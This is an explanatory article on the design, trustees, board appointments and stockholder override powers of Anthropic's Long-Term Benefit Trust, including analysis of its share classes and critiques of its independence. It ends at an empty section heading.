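# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: design, trustees and critiques

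## What the Trust is and how it elects directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of up to five trustees who elect a majority of the board of directors of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and do not sit on its board. Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023 as a way to hold the company to its public mission, and kept it when the company listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026.

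### Why the legal form was not enough

A corporation's board of directors selects and supervises the senior managers, above all the chief executive, and those managers hire and manage everyone else. Stockholders ordinarily elect the directors, and can remove them or sue them for failing in their legal duties. Many directors take part of their pay in stock, so their own wealth depends partly on the share price. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it argued that these mechanisms all push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first, even where the law lets them weigh other considerations.

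Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves fairly well by bargaining with a company over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders an externality, and factory pollution is the usual example. Anthropic expected AI to have larger externalities than any before, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, but also enormous gains for health and safety. It also judged that laws and social norms had not yet caught up with the technology. On that view, a board answerable only to investors would be taking risks on behalf of people who had no say in the company.

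Anthropic said that commercial success and public benefit mostly support each other from day to day, because safety research needs the most advanced models and building those takes money. It intended the Trust for rare, high-stakes decisions in which the two might conflict. It gave the example of company leaders who are tempted to be first to market when they ought to be checking a new model for catastrophic risks or securing it against theft by a foreign state.

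Anthropic already had one safeguard, its status as a public benefit corporation. The directors of this type of for-profit Delaware company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its founding document. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 before the company sold shares to the public, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Few large companies have taken this form. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, noted that Anthropic was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation.

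The duty to balance does not rank the things to be balanced, so directors who weigh a safety concern and then choose the commercial option appear to have done what the form requires. The form's main practical effect is to shield a board that gives up some profit for safety from lawsuits by angry investors, according to a TechCrunch report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). This protection helps directors who already want to act on the mission, but it gives other directors no reason to do so.

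The public benefit corporation form is weakest in enforcement. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove or sue directors. Someone harmed by a reckless product launch cannot vote out the directors who approved it or sue them for neglecting the public purpose, but stockholders who dislike a cautious board can replace it at the next election. To address this, Anthropic kept the stockholders' exclusive rights and created a new stockholder, the Trust, with different motives.

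### The purpose trust and its stock

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in October 2023, gives the fullest account of the original design. John Morley, who teaches at Yale Law School, wrote it with David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The three drafted the design as Anthropic's outside counsel, and their account is favourable, but it describes the mechanism precisely.

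In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows and which has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Its goal is the same as Anthropic's: the trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of those it affects. Because there are no beneficiaries to sue, the founding documents must name someone else who can enforce the trustees' duties. The Trust Agreement, the contract that sets out the trustees' powers, gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no enforcer from outside the company and its investors. The Trust therefore has the same gap that Anthropic had identified in the public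 benefit corporation, where the public cannot enforce a duty that exists for its benefit.

Five voting trustees make the Trust's decisions. A sixth trustee, the administrative trustee, is a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers meant to keep the Trust under Delaware's courts and law.

The Trust owns a special class of Anthropic shares called Class T stock. Anthropic created it in 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round, by amending its certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets the rights of each class of stock. Only the Trust may hold Class T stock. The stock lets the Trust elect and remove certain directors, known as Class T directors, but not vote on the other matters that go to stockholders generally. The stock carried a very small financial claim on the company in 2023 and none by the time of the S-1, so trustees cannot make money for the Trust by raising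 Anthropic's profits.

The Trust's power to elect directors doesn't depend on how many shares it holds, because the right belongs to Class T stock as a class and the Trust holds the whole class. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes the certificate then in force, reports that the Trust once held 1,000 Class T shares and has held one since September 2026.

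The power to remove directors matters as much as the power to elect them, because a director who knows that the trustees can replace him has a reason to keep the mission in mind after his appointment. Anthropic found that the public benefit corporation lacked this incentive. According to the S-1, the Trust "generally" has these powers, but 凤凰网 reported a limit on them. For one designated Class T seat, a committee of the board can reject the Trust's choice, or its removal of a director without cause, and send the matter to a vote of employees.

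### From one seat to a majority

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into the documents for its first large funding round, the Series A, in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic spent the time until then reworking the legal structure and looking for trustees.

The 2023 certificate gave the Trust its power in stages. Anthropic's board then had five seats, and the Trust could fill one at the start, later two, and finally three, a majority. Each increase would come with the passage of time or when Anthropic reached a fundraising milestone. Neither Morley and colleagues nor Anthropic's announcement gave a date or a sum of money for the second and third seats. Anthropic did set an outer limit of four years, or 2027, for the Trust to elect a majority. In the same amendment, the company created a seat for a director elected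 by the Series C and later investors, to give investors direct representation on the board.

Anthropic gave two reasons for going slowly. It regarded the Trust as an experiment and wanted room to correct mistakes before the trustees held full power. It also thought that a young company works best with simple governance, and that checks become more important as its effects on society grow. A sceptic could answer that the plan left the Trust weakest while the company was establishing its practices, although the transition was limited to four years.

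Anthropic met the limit more than a year early. The board has grown to seven seats, and the Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, under the charter Anthropic used while it was still a private company. The date comes from Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus and credits a bot as co-author. The count of four out of seven also appears in the LessWrong post, the TechCrunch report and *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that the Swiss business magazine Bilanz ran in German.

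The Trust has the right to elect four directors, but those seats have not always been filled. It filled its fourth seat in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another Class T director resigned in May, according to loops, and the board still had a vacancy in late October. Between gaining the right to elect a majority and a few weeks before the listing, the Trust had an actual majority on the board for less than two months. This is consistent with the S-1, which describes Class T directors as a majority of the *authorized* members of the board, a count that includes vacant seats.

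### Notice, information and advice

The Trust also has the right to advance notice of certain major actions, which Anthropic described in 2023 as those that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. loops found two examples in the certificate of October 2026: the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else, and the transfer of a majority of Anthropic's shares. Either could move control of powerful models out of the company and beyond the reach of directors the Trust had elected.

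Notice is a weaker right than consent. According to the summary at the top of the Bilanz article, the Trust can stop company decisions, but the powers that Anthropic, its lawyers and loops describe do not include a veto. A trustee who learned of a planned sale and objected would have to persuade the directors, or replace some of them in time. How much warning the Trust receives therefore matters, because a few days might not be enough to find and elect a new director.

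Under a separate agreement, the trustees may also request any information or company resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, according to Morley and colleagues. Anthropic may refuse a request if, for example, it needs to protect confidential customer data or the expense or effort would clearly outweigh the benefit to the Trust. The right to information supports the trustees' power to elect directors, since it is hard to judge whether a director should stay without knowing much about the company's conduct.

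Finally, the trustees give advice. When Anthropic announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a new trustee, it said the Trust selects directors and advises the board and leadership on how to increase the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks. In 2026, when the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke was appointed, Anthropic went further and called the Trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Any such check is indirect, because nobody at Anthropic has to follow the trustees' advice.

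The board and the managers under it run Anthropic. The Trust cannot order the company to delay a model, set a safety budget or dismiss the chief executive, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Like all directors of a Delaware corporation, the Class T directors owe their legal duties to the corporation, not to the trustees who elected them. A Class T director who followed the trustees' orders against his own judgment of what those duties required would be in breach. Anthropic has written that a majority of the board will be accountable to the Trust as well as to stockholders, but by this it means accountability through the power to elect and remove directors.

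A Voting Agreement could narrow even that power. The certificate of October 2026 implies that the Trust is party to such an agreement, which was not public at the time. loops suggested that the agreement might bind the Trust to appoint directors in particular ways. This is conjecture, but publishing the agreement would easily settle the question.

### Counting votes on a seven-seat board

Suppose the board has to decide whether to postpone the release of a new model, and the four Class T directors favour the delay while the other three oppose it. If everyone is present, the motion passes by four votes to three. The same four could also defeat any proposal from the other three. The arrangement is designed to work this way, but it depends on the Class T directors voting together, which nothing obliges them to do.

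If the board lost one Class T director, as happened in May 2026, it would split three to three. Under the certificate in force in October 2026, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter, as loops explains. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held a board seat that common stockholders filled. If he opposed the delay, the release would go ahead.

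Without the rule, a tied motion would fail for lack of a majority, so three Class T directors could block proposals even though they could not pass their own. Under the rule, they cannot block proposals either if the chief executive opposes them.

| Directors present | Vote | A motion the Class T directors support | A motion they oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4–3 | Passes | Fails |
| One Class T director missing; chief executive breaks ties and sides with the others | 3–3 | Fails | Passes |
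| One Class T director missing; no tie-break | 3–3 | Fails | Fails |

A motion to dismiss the chief executive would presumably count as a conflict of interest, so he would not have the deciding vote, but a three-to-three tie would still defeat the motion. To remove him against the wishes of the other directors, the Trust needs all four of its seats filled and all four of those directors to agree.

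The tie-break rule is documented in the certificate of October 2026, but whether it survived the listing is unconfirmed. loops expected Anthropic to amend its certificate again just before the share sale closed. Zinner reports that the company did adopt a new charter, under which a general stockholder vote elects the three remaining directors and the founders' special share carries a majority of that vote. The summary of voting rights at the front of the S-1 does not mention ties. Filling the vacant seat would make the rule matter less, but the board could still split three to three if a single Class T director were absent or recused.

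## Who the trustees are and whom they have put on the board

The trustees' power to elect directors is a check on Anthropic only if the trustees are independent of the company. In the S-1, Anthropic describes the Trust as "intended to operate as an independent body", which is an aim. Independence can mean that trustees own no part of the company, don't work for it, aren't chosen by it, or can find out what it is doing without asking it. The Trust does well on ownership but much less well on access to information.

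### Ownership, employment, selection and information

When Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it said that trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. It did not give the amount then or when it announced earlier trustees. The amount matters because a large fee would give a trustee a reason to want another term, which a modest fee would hardly do.

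The ban on equity concerns the trustees' own money. In those announcements Anthropic does not mention a similar rule for the organizations they run, and two of the current trustees run nonprofits. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that in October 2026 the company promised 5% of its shares to a new fund, separate from the Trust, that will donate to philanthropic organizations. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, those shares would be worth about $48 billion. A grant from the fund to a trustee's employer would create a tie that the ban does not cover, though there is no report of such a grant.

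No trustee is publicly known to have held a job at Anthropic while serving. Advising the company is less clearly separated from overseeing it. Anthropic said that Bernanke would lend his insight to its economic research, so he helps with some of the work of a company he is supposed to oversee. Economic research is far removed from a decision to release a dangerous model, but the trustees are meant to advise as well as oversee, and people who help shape a plan may find it harder to judge afterwards.

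Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Since then, the trustees have elected new trustees, usually described by Anthropic as being done "in consultation with" the company. According to Morley and colleagues, this means the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive and consider their views, but they don't have to follow them. The company still gets to comment on every candidate, and Morley and colleagues describe no similar right for anyone outside it.

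Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues say this lets trustees re-evaluate one another often and drop a weak member without a formal dismissal. The short terms give the company no direct power, since it has no vote on renewal. But a trustee who disagrees with the others comes up for renewal by them within a year, so longer terms would better protect a lone dissenter. In early October 2026, loops noted that the Trust Agreement might contain further rules on selection, which outsiders could not check because Anthropic had not published it. Two weeks later, Bilanz still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed.

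The Trust's weakest point is its access to information. The trustees can request information from Anthropic, but this leaves the company as the main source of evidence about itself. Morley and colleagues describe access to the company's resources and mention no staff or budget of the Trust's own. The trustees also have other demanding jobs. When The Harvard Crimson asked the newest trustee, Christopher Stubbs, to comment on his appointment, he referred all questions to Anthropic (*Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down*, 2026). This is minor evidence, but it suggests that the Trust has no office of its own to handle press enquiries.

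### Nine trustees in three years

| Trustee | Main post when appointed | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
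| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished Fellow, Brookings Institution | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy, Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving |

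The founding trustees came mostly from AI safety and global development. Christiano's Alignment Research Center studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Shah and Bahl ran health and anti-poverty charities. Robinson ran an organization in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the greatest risks. He later led the Centre for Effective Altruism. Matheny's RAND is a large policy research institute that does much of its work for the American government.

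Matheny left within months, to avoid potential conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's explanation of both departures and its promise that the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". The trustees did not do so until June 2025, when they appointed Fontaine, who had worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress.

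Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced their departure together with Cuéllar's arrival. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court and served under three presidents. Bernanke joined on 9 July. He chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, through the financial crisis, and won the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics for his research on banks and financial crises. Stubbs, who joined on 21 October, was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is speeding up. He was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024 and sits on JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence and technology.

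The fifth seat was empty on the day Stubbs joined, and there is no public sign of an appointment since. As the table shows, the Trust has not had five members since Matheny resigned in December 2023, although Kahn dates the vacancy to Cuéllar's departure in August 2026. It had only three members from April 2024 to June 2025, from January to July 2026, and from August to October 2026. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have chosen a director of one of the world's most valuable companies during those periods. Four trustees could split evenly, and Morley and colleagues do not explain how the Trust would resolve a tied vote.

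### From AI safety to national security, law, economics and science

Anthropic has described the trustees' expertise in the same words since 2023, although the membership has changed: AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four people serving after Stubbs's appointment made a career in AI safety research. Cuéllar, who has since left, came closer than they do because he had co-led California's working group on the most advanced AI models.

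Anthropic defends the broader membership by saying that advanced AI will affect health, security and democratic institutions as well as technology and business. The change also suits the trustees' main task, which is to choose directors, not to test models. That requires good judgement of people and institutions, and experience of standing firm under pressure. Bernanke has more of that experience than almost anyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) called him a rare heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised Stubbs for following the evidence against the prevailing view in his field, a habit that would be useful in an overseer.

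The case against the change rests on the decisions Anthropic created the Trust for, such as whether to hold back a new model for safety checks. A trustee who cannot assess such checks has to rely on someone else's assessment, and most of the people who know the details work at Anthropic. Losing technical knowledge therefore makes the Trust's dependence on the company for information more serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

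There is also some risk that Anthropic welcomes trustees who share its view of the world. When the Trust appointed Fontaine, the company quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the need for democracies to keep the lead in responsible AI development. A trustee who agrees might accept faster development than one who worries mainly about accidents. Too little is public about Fontaine's work as a trustee to test this, and in his own statement he spoke of security, jobs and human relationships. The two arguments are easier to reconcile than they look, because the Trust could give its empty seat to a safety researcher and keep all its current members.

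### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

On 4 August 2026 Anthropic named Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee for less than seven months and gave up his seat on the Trust to take the post. He manages relations with the American government and with the other countries where Anthropic operates, and reports to Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*).

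Nobody has reported that Cuéllar favoured the company in any decision he made as a trustee, and he did not hold both positions at once. He also does not seem to have joined the Trust to get a job, since in January he was planning to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme.

If the job was not in prospect in January, Cuéllar and Anthropic must have discussed it while he was a trustee. During those months the Trust appointed Narasimhan to Anthropic's board and Bernanke as a trustee, and it had to look for a new director after Jay Kreps resigned in May. The most important question is whether Cuéllar took part in any of this work after the talks began, but neither Dastin nor Anthropic says when they started. A record showing that he recused himself would answer most of the criticism.

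Many governments make senior officials wait before working for companies they have regulated, so that the hope of a job does not influence their decisions. Neither Dastin nor Morley and colleagues mention such a rule for trustees. Cuéllar went straight from one role to the other, so he did not serve a long waiting period. The Trust Agreement might contain a rule that the parties waived, but a rule waived the first time it applied would offer little protection.

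Cuéllar's move therefore mainly shows a limit of the rules. A ban on equity removes one financial motive, but a trustee may still hope for a well-paid job at the company, perhaps with stock. A reputation like Cuéllar's or Bernanke's doesn't rule out this motive, since Cuéllar had two posts waiting at Stanford and went to Anthropic anyway. Matheny had set a stricter standard in 2023, when he resigned over conflicts that had not yet arisen.

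Stubbs's ties to the company are weaker. Until three weeks before his appointment, he was the senior adviser on AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and helped secure access to several companies' models, including Claude. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI. The Harvard Crimson also reported that his successor as adviser had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic, and that Cuéllar has sat on Harvard's highest governing body since 2019. A customer does not gain when its supplier's profits rise, so this interest is weaker than an investor's. Still, it would be reasonable to expect Stubbs to stay out of Harvard's decisions about buying Claude.

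### The directors and the empty seats

The trustees have put four people on the board. Jay Kreps co-founded the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix. Chris Liddell worked in the Trump White House. Vas Narasimhan, a physician, runs Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Daniela Amodei argued that Narasimhan already brings powerful technology to people safely, and drug companies must indeed prove safety to a regulator before they sell. None of the four comes from AI safety research. As Anthropic describes it, the ban on equity applies to trustees but not to the directors they elect.

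When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say that the Trust had chosen him. loops inferred this by elimination, and a later announcement supports it. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority of the seven-member board. Other stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, so the Trust must have appointed the other four, including Liddell.

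| Trust's right to elect | When it gained the right | When it used it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One director | 2023 | May 2024 (Kreps) | About eight months from the Trust's announcement |
| Two directors | Not established | May 2025 (Hastings) | Unknown |
| Three directors | Not established | February 2026 (Liddell) | Unknown |
| Four directors | February 2026 | April 2026 (Narasimhan) | About two months |
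| A successor to Kreps | May 2026 | Seat still vacant in late October 2026 | At least five months |

The missing dates matter because they may include the start of the longest delay. Longterm Wiki, an online database, dates the Trust's right to elect three of the five directors to November 2024, but marks the entry as unverifiable. If the date is right, the Trust took about fifteen months to fill a third seat.

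There are innocent explanations for slow appointments. Good candidates for such a board are few and busy, many have conflicts of interest, and Anthropic needed a year to find the first trustees. loops presumed that Kreps also resigned because of a conflict of interest, in which case the Trust may have had little warning. It was also short of members for much of the time. But an empty Class T seat deprives the Trust of its majority on the board, and Kreps's seat stayed empty through the months in which Anthropic was settling its governance as a public company. There is no public sign of a successor.

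### The board's committees

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters article on the S-1, reported that Anthropic had set up a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Both are Class T directors, so the directors who dealt most closely with safety questions in October 2026 owed their seats to the Trust. But with only two members, the committee has a narrow range of expertise and must rely on Anthropic's staff for technical judgements. Hastings, also a Class T director, was the lead independent director.

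The Trust had less influence over the make-up of the nominating and corporate governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, which keeps managers from picking the people who will supervise them. It exempts "controlled companies", where one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. This lets a manager help choose directors, although the Trust was meant to make the board more independent of management.

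How much this matters depends on which directors the committee helps to choose. The Trust elects the Class T directors, so a manager on the committee cannot simply fill those seats. But Amodei also chairs the board, and the trustees must consult her, as a director, about new trustees. Anthropic could have declined to use the exemption and kept the committee independent without changing the Trust's powers.

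## Who can override or dissolve the Trust

The trustees can restrain Anthropic only as long as nobody can take away their powers. Discussions of the Trust often conflate four ways of opposing it: changing the Trust Agreement, converting or abolishing the Class T stock, suing the trustees, and outvoting the directors they elect. Different groups hold these powers, and their effects differ greatly. If the directors they elected are outvoted, the trustees can still replace a director the next day, but a change to the Trust Agreement could end the trustees' role.

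### Four powers and their holders

| Power | Who holds it | Must the trustees agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the Trust Agreement | Trustees and stockholders together, or a large enough majority of stockholders alone | Not if the stockholder majority is large enough |
| Convert Class T stock into ordinary stock | The Trust together with a supermajority of several classes of stock | Yes, under the certificate in force in October 2026 |
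| Sue to enforce the trustees' duties | Anthropic, and groups of stockholders with a large enough, long-held stake | No |
| Outvote the Class T directors | The other directors, if a Class T seat is empty or the Class T directors disagree | No |

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust Agreement. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or a supermajority of stockholders could impose one. Until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, they could also agree on a change with the directors. Under those terms, this last route closed by February 2026. That made sense because a board mostly chosen by the trustees would hardly be independent of them.

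The Class T stock has stronger protection on paper. The certificate that loops analyzed in October 2026 allows the stock to be converted into common stock only if the Trust consents and a supermajority of several classes of stock approves. Delaware law also protects the stock by requiring a board to approve any amendment to the certificate before stockholders vote on it, and by giving a separate vote to any class of stock whose rights the amendment would damage. The Trust elects most of the directors and holds all the Class T stock, so it could resist an amendment at both stages.

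However, this protection may be no stronger than the Trust Agreement. If stockholders can rewrite that agreement without the trustees, they might be able to get the consent the certificate requires, either by replacing the trustees with people who would agree to the conversion or by instructing the existing trustees to agree.

A successful lawsuit would make the trustees follow the Trust Agreement but would not let the plaintiffs rewrite it. However, the Trust's purpose includes profit as well as the mission, so investors could sue trustees they thought had ignored profit. Even a weak case might make trustees more cautious.

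Outsiders cannot use these powers to pick a trustee directly. According to Zinner, the trustees appoint new members by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei.

### The "failsafe" and the 2024 critique

Morley and colleagues called the stockholders' power to act alone "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. They wrote that the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic gained experience with the Trust and as more powerful technology increased the need for commitment. The failsafe fits their description of the Trust as a modest experiment, which investors should be able to stop if it goes badly.

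There is a reasonable case for such a power. The trustees choose their own successors, so without an override nobody outside the Trust could correct a group that had become incompetent or had lost sight of its purpose. But the Trust is meant to balance stockholders' financial interests with the public's, and stockholders could use the same power against trustees who were doing their job well. The size of the required majority therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic did not announce it. Anthropic said in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the design gave trustees "sufficient independence" to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

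In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, argued mainly that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing the threshold. He warned that a few investors, possibly including Amazon and Google, might hold a large part of the stock. He also did not understand the clause that lets stockholders enforce the Trust, and wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement. He showed only that the public information was consistent with a powerless Trust.

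One reply suggested a harmless reason for the enforcement clause's requirement that stockholders hold their stake for some time before they can sue. The wait would stop an activist investor from buying shares and immediately attacking the Trust over the cost of its safety commitments. This explanation doesn't cover how large the stake must be or how easily stockholders could use the separate override.

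After the critique appeared, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Jay Kreps to the board. Stein-Perlman welcomed the news in an update to the post, but suspected that the appointment was late and that Anthropic had announced it then to limit bad publicity. He was only about 75% confident that something like this had happened, based on the timing. The appointment showed that the Trust could use its power to elect directors, but not whether stockholders could take that power away.

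### What the certificate showed

Stein-Perlman then obtained the company's founding document and discussed it in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, which gave outsiders figures to examine. Longterm Wiki lists a threshold of 75% of voting power for amending the Trust provisions before November 2025. The reported threshold after that date is 85%, consistent with the promise that the required supermajority would grow.

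An automated check on Longterm Wiki found that the 75% vote was only one of two alternative routes. The other involved majorities of the founders' stock and of preferred stock, the type that investors in private companies usually hold, so a coalition with less than 75% of the votes might have been enough. The check also found that the 75% count excluded non-voting preferred stock and Class T stock. This partly answers the worry about Amazon and Google, because an investor could not use non-voting shares to help reach 75%.

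Stein-Perlman wrote that the subject was not a high priority for him, but that he was annoyed when Anthropic "brags about its LTBT without having justified that it's great". He was more concerned that the Trust had not replaced Matheny and Christiano. Other readers of the certificate asked how stockholders could call a vote against the Trust once it had elected most of the board, and whether the Voting Agreement let anyone direct the votes of the Class T stock.

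The reported 85% rule is hard to reconcile with what loops found in October 2026, that no provision in the certificate lets other stockholders override the Trust. Anthropic had amended the certificate in September 2026, so the two accounts concern different versions, and Anthropic may have removed the rule or moved it elsewhere. The percentages may also have only ever governed changes to the Class T stock that needed the Trust's consent as well, in which case they were never the threshold for the failsafe.

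loops concluded that the means of dissolving the Trust must lie in the Trust's own documents, and presumed that a large majority of stockholders could use it. This agrees with Morley and colleagues, who had described the failsafe as one of the ways to amend the Trust. The best reading is that the override sits in the Trust Agreement. Whether its threshold is 85% remains uncertain.

The Trust agreement was still secret when loops wrote. Anthropic appears to have published it on 26 October 2026, more than three years after announcing the Trust. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 of the 33 exhibits to the S-1. Publishing the agreement would meet the main demand of the 2024 critique. Rijo also lists a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but nothing called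 a Voting Agreement. Private companies commonly end voting agreements when they go public, so the one loops worried about may no longer matter.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's listing changed who could vote as a stockholder. The company now has five classes of common stock, three of which have no economic value.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders, among others | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
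| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few listed matters | No |
| F | The Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Election and removal of Class T directors | No |

The general vote covers ordinary stockholder matters and the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warned against adding the Trust's power to the founders' 50.1% as if they were shares of the same vote. The founders' majority in the general vote gives them no say in who fills the four Class T seats.

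Amazon and Google, the investors in Stein-Perlman's example, held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the listing, according to Zinner. Their Class N shares carry no general vote. A Class N share usually becomes a Class A share when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, which gives the buyer a vote. But new Class A shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%, and a united Founder LLC would still outvote all the Class A holders together.

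### The Founder LLC

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) names the LLC's seven members: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. The LLC decides by majority, so any four members can direct the whole 50.1%. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a judgement that public stockholders cannot vote to reverse.

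Founder control is common among technology companies. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version separates votes from wealth to an unusual degree. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and can keep a say over the Class F vote even after giving away 98%. Charities also do not always control the votes of donated shares. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares held by charities.

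If the founders cannot reach a majority, the LLC casts the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose that one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a board candidate. If 60% of the Class A votes go to the candidate, so do 60% of the Class F votes, and the candidate wins. The Class A stockholders, who include the founders, therefore decide when the founders are deadlocked.

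The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. Each departure gives the remaining members more influence. If three were left, two of them would make a majority and could win any general vote at Anthropic, though they still could not elect a Class T director.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

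Mowshowitz read the S-1 as giving the founders effective control of Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and wrote that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. The claim about overruling the Trust is much stronger than saying that the founders hold a majority of the general vote. He cites no clause or percentage for it in his list of main points, and the summary of voting rights at the front of the S-1 doesn't mention an override.

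One known rule, reported by 凤凰网, supports a limited version of the claim. It lets a board committee send disputes over a designated Class T seat to employees. Zinner also notes that one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that Anthropic planned to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, which fits this arrangement.

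A single seat matters because the Trust's majority on the board is only four to three. Suppose the trustees want to dismiss the director in the designated seat, without cause, because he keeps siding with the three directors elected by the founders' vote. If the committee objects and the employees support the objection, he stays. He and those three can then outvote the other three Class T directors, even though the trustees formally elect a majority of the board. If the dispute were over a new candidate and the seat stayed empty, the board could split three to three.

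Under this rule, the founders would need the committee to object and the employees to side with it. Employees who joined Anthropic for its mission might well support the Trust. But managers decide employees' pay and promotion, so an employee vote is less independent of management than a vote of the trustees. Rijo reports that employees also lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. This takes the vote away from some of the people freest to criticize the company.

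Mowshowitz may have meant a broader power, such as a combined vote of Class F and Class E stock to change the Trust Agreement. The rule for the designated seat would not allow that. Under that rule, the Trust could lose its working majority, but it would keep its other three seats, its Class T share and its legal existence.

### What an 85% rule would mean now

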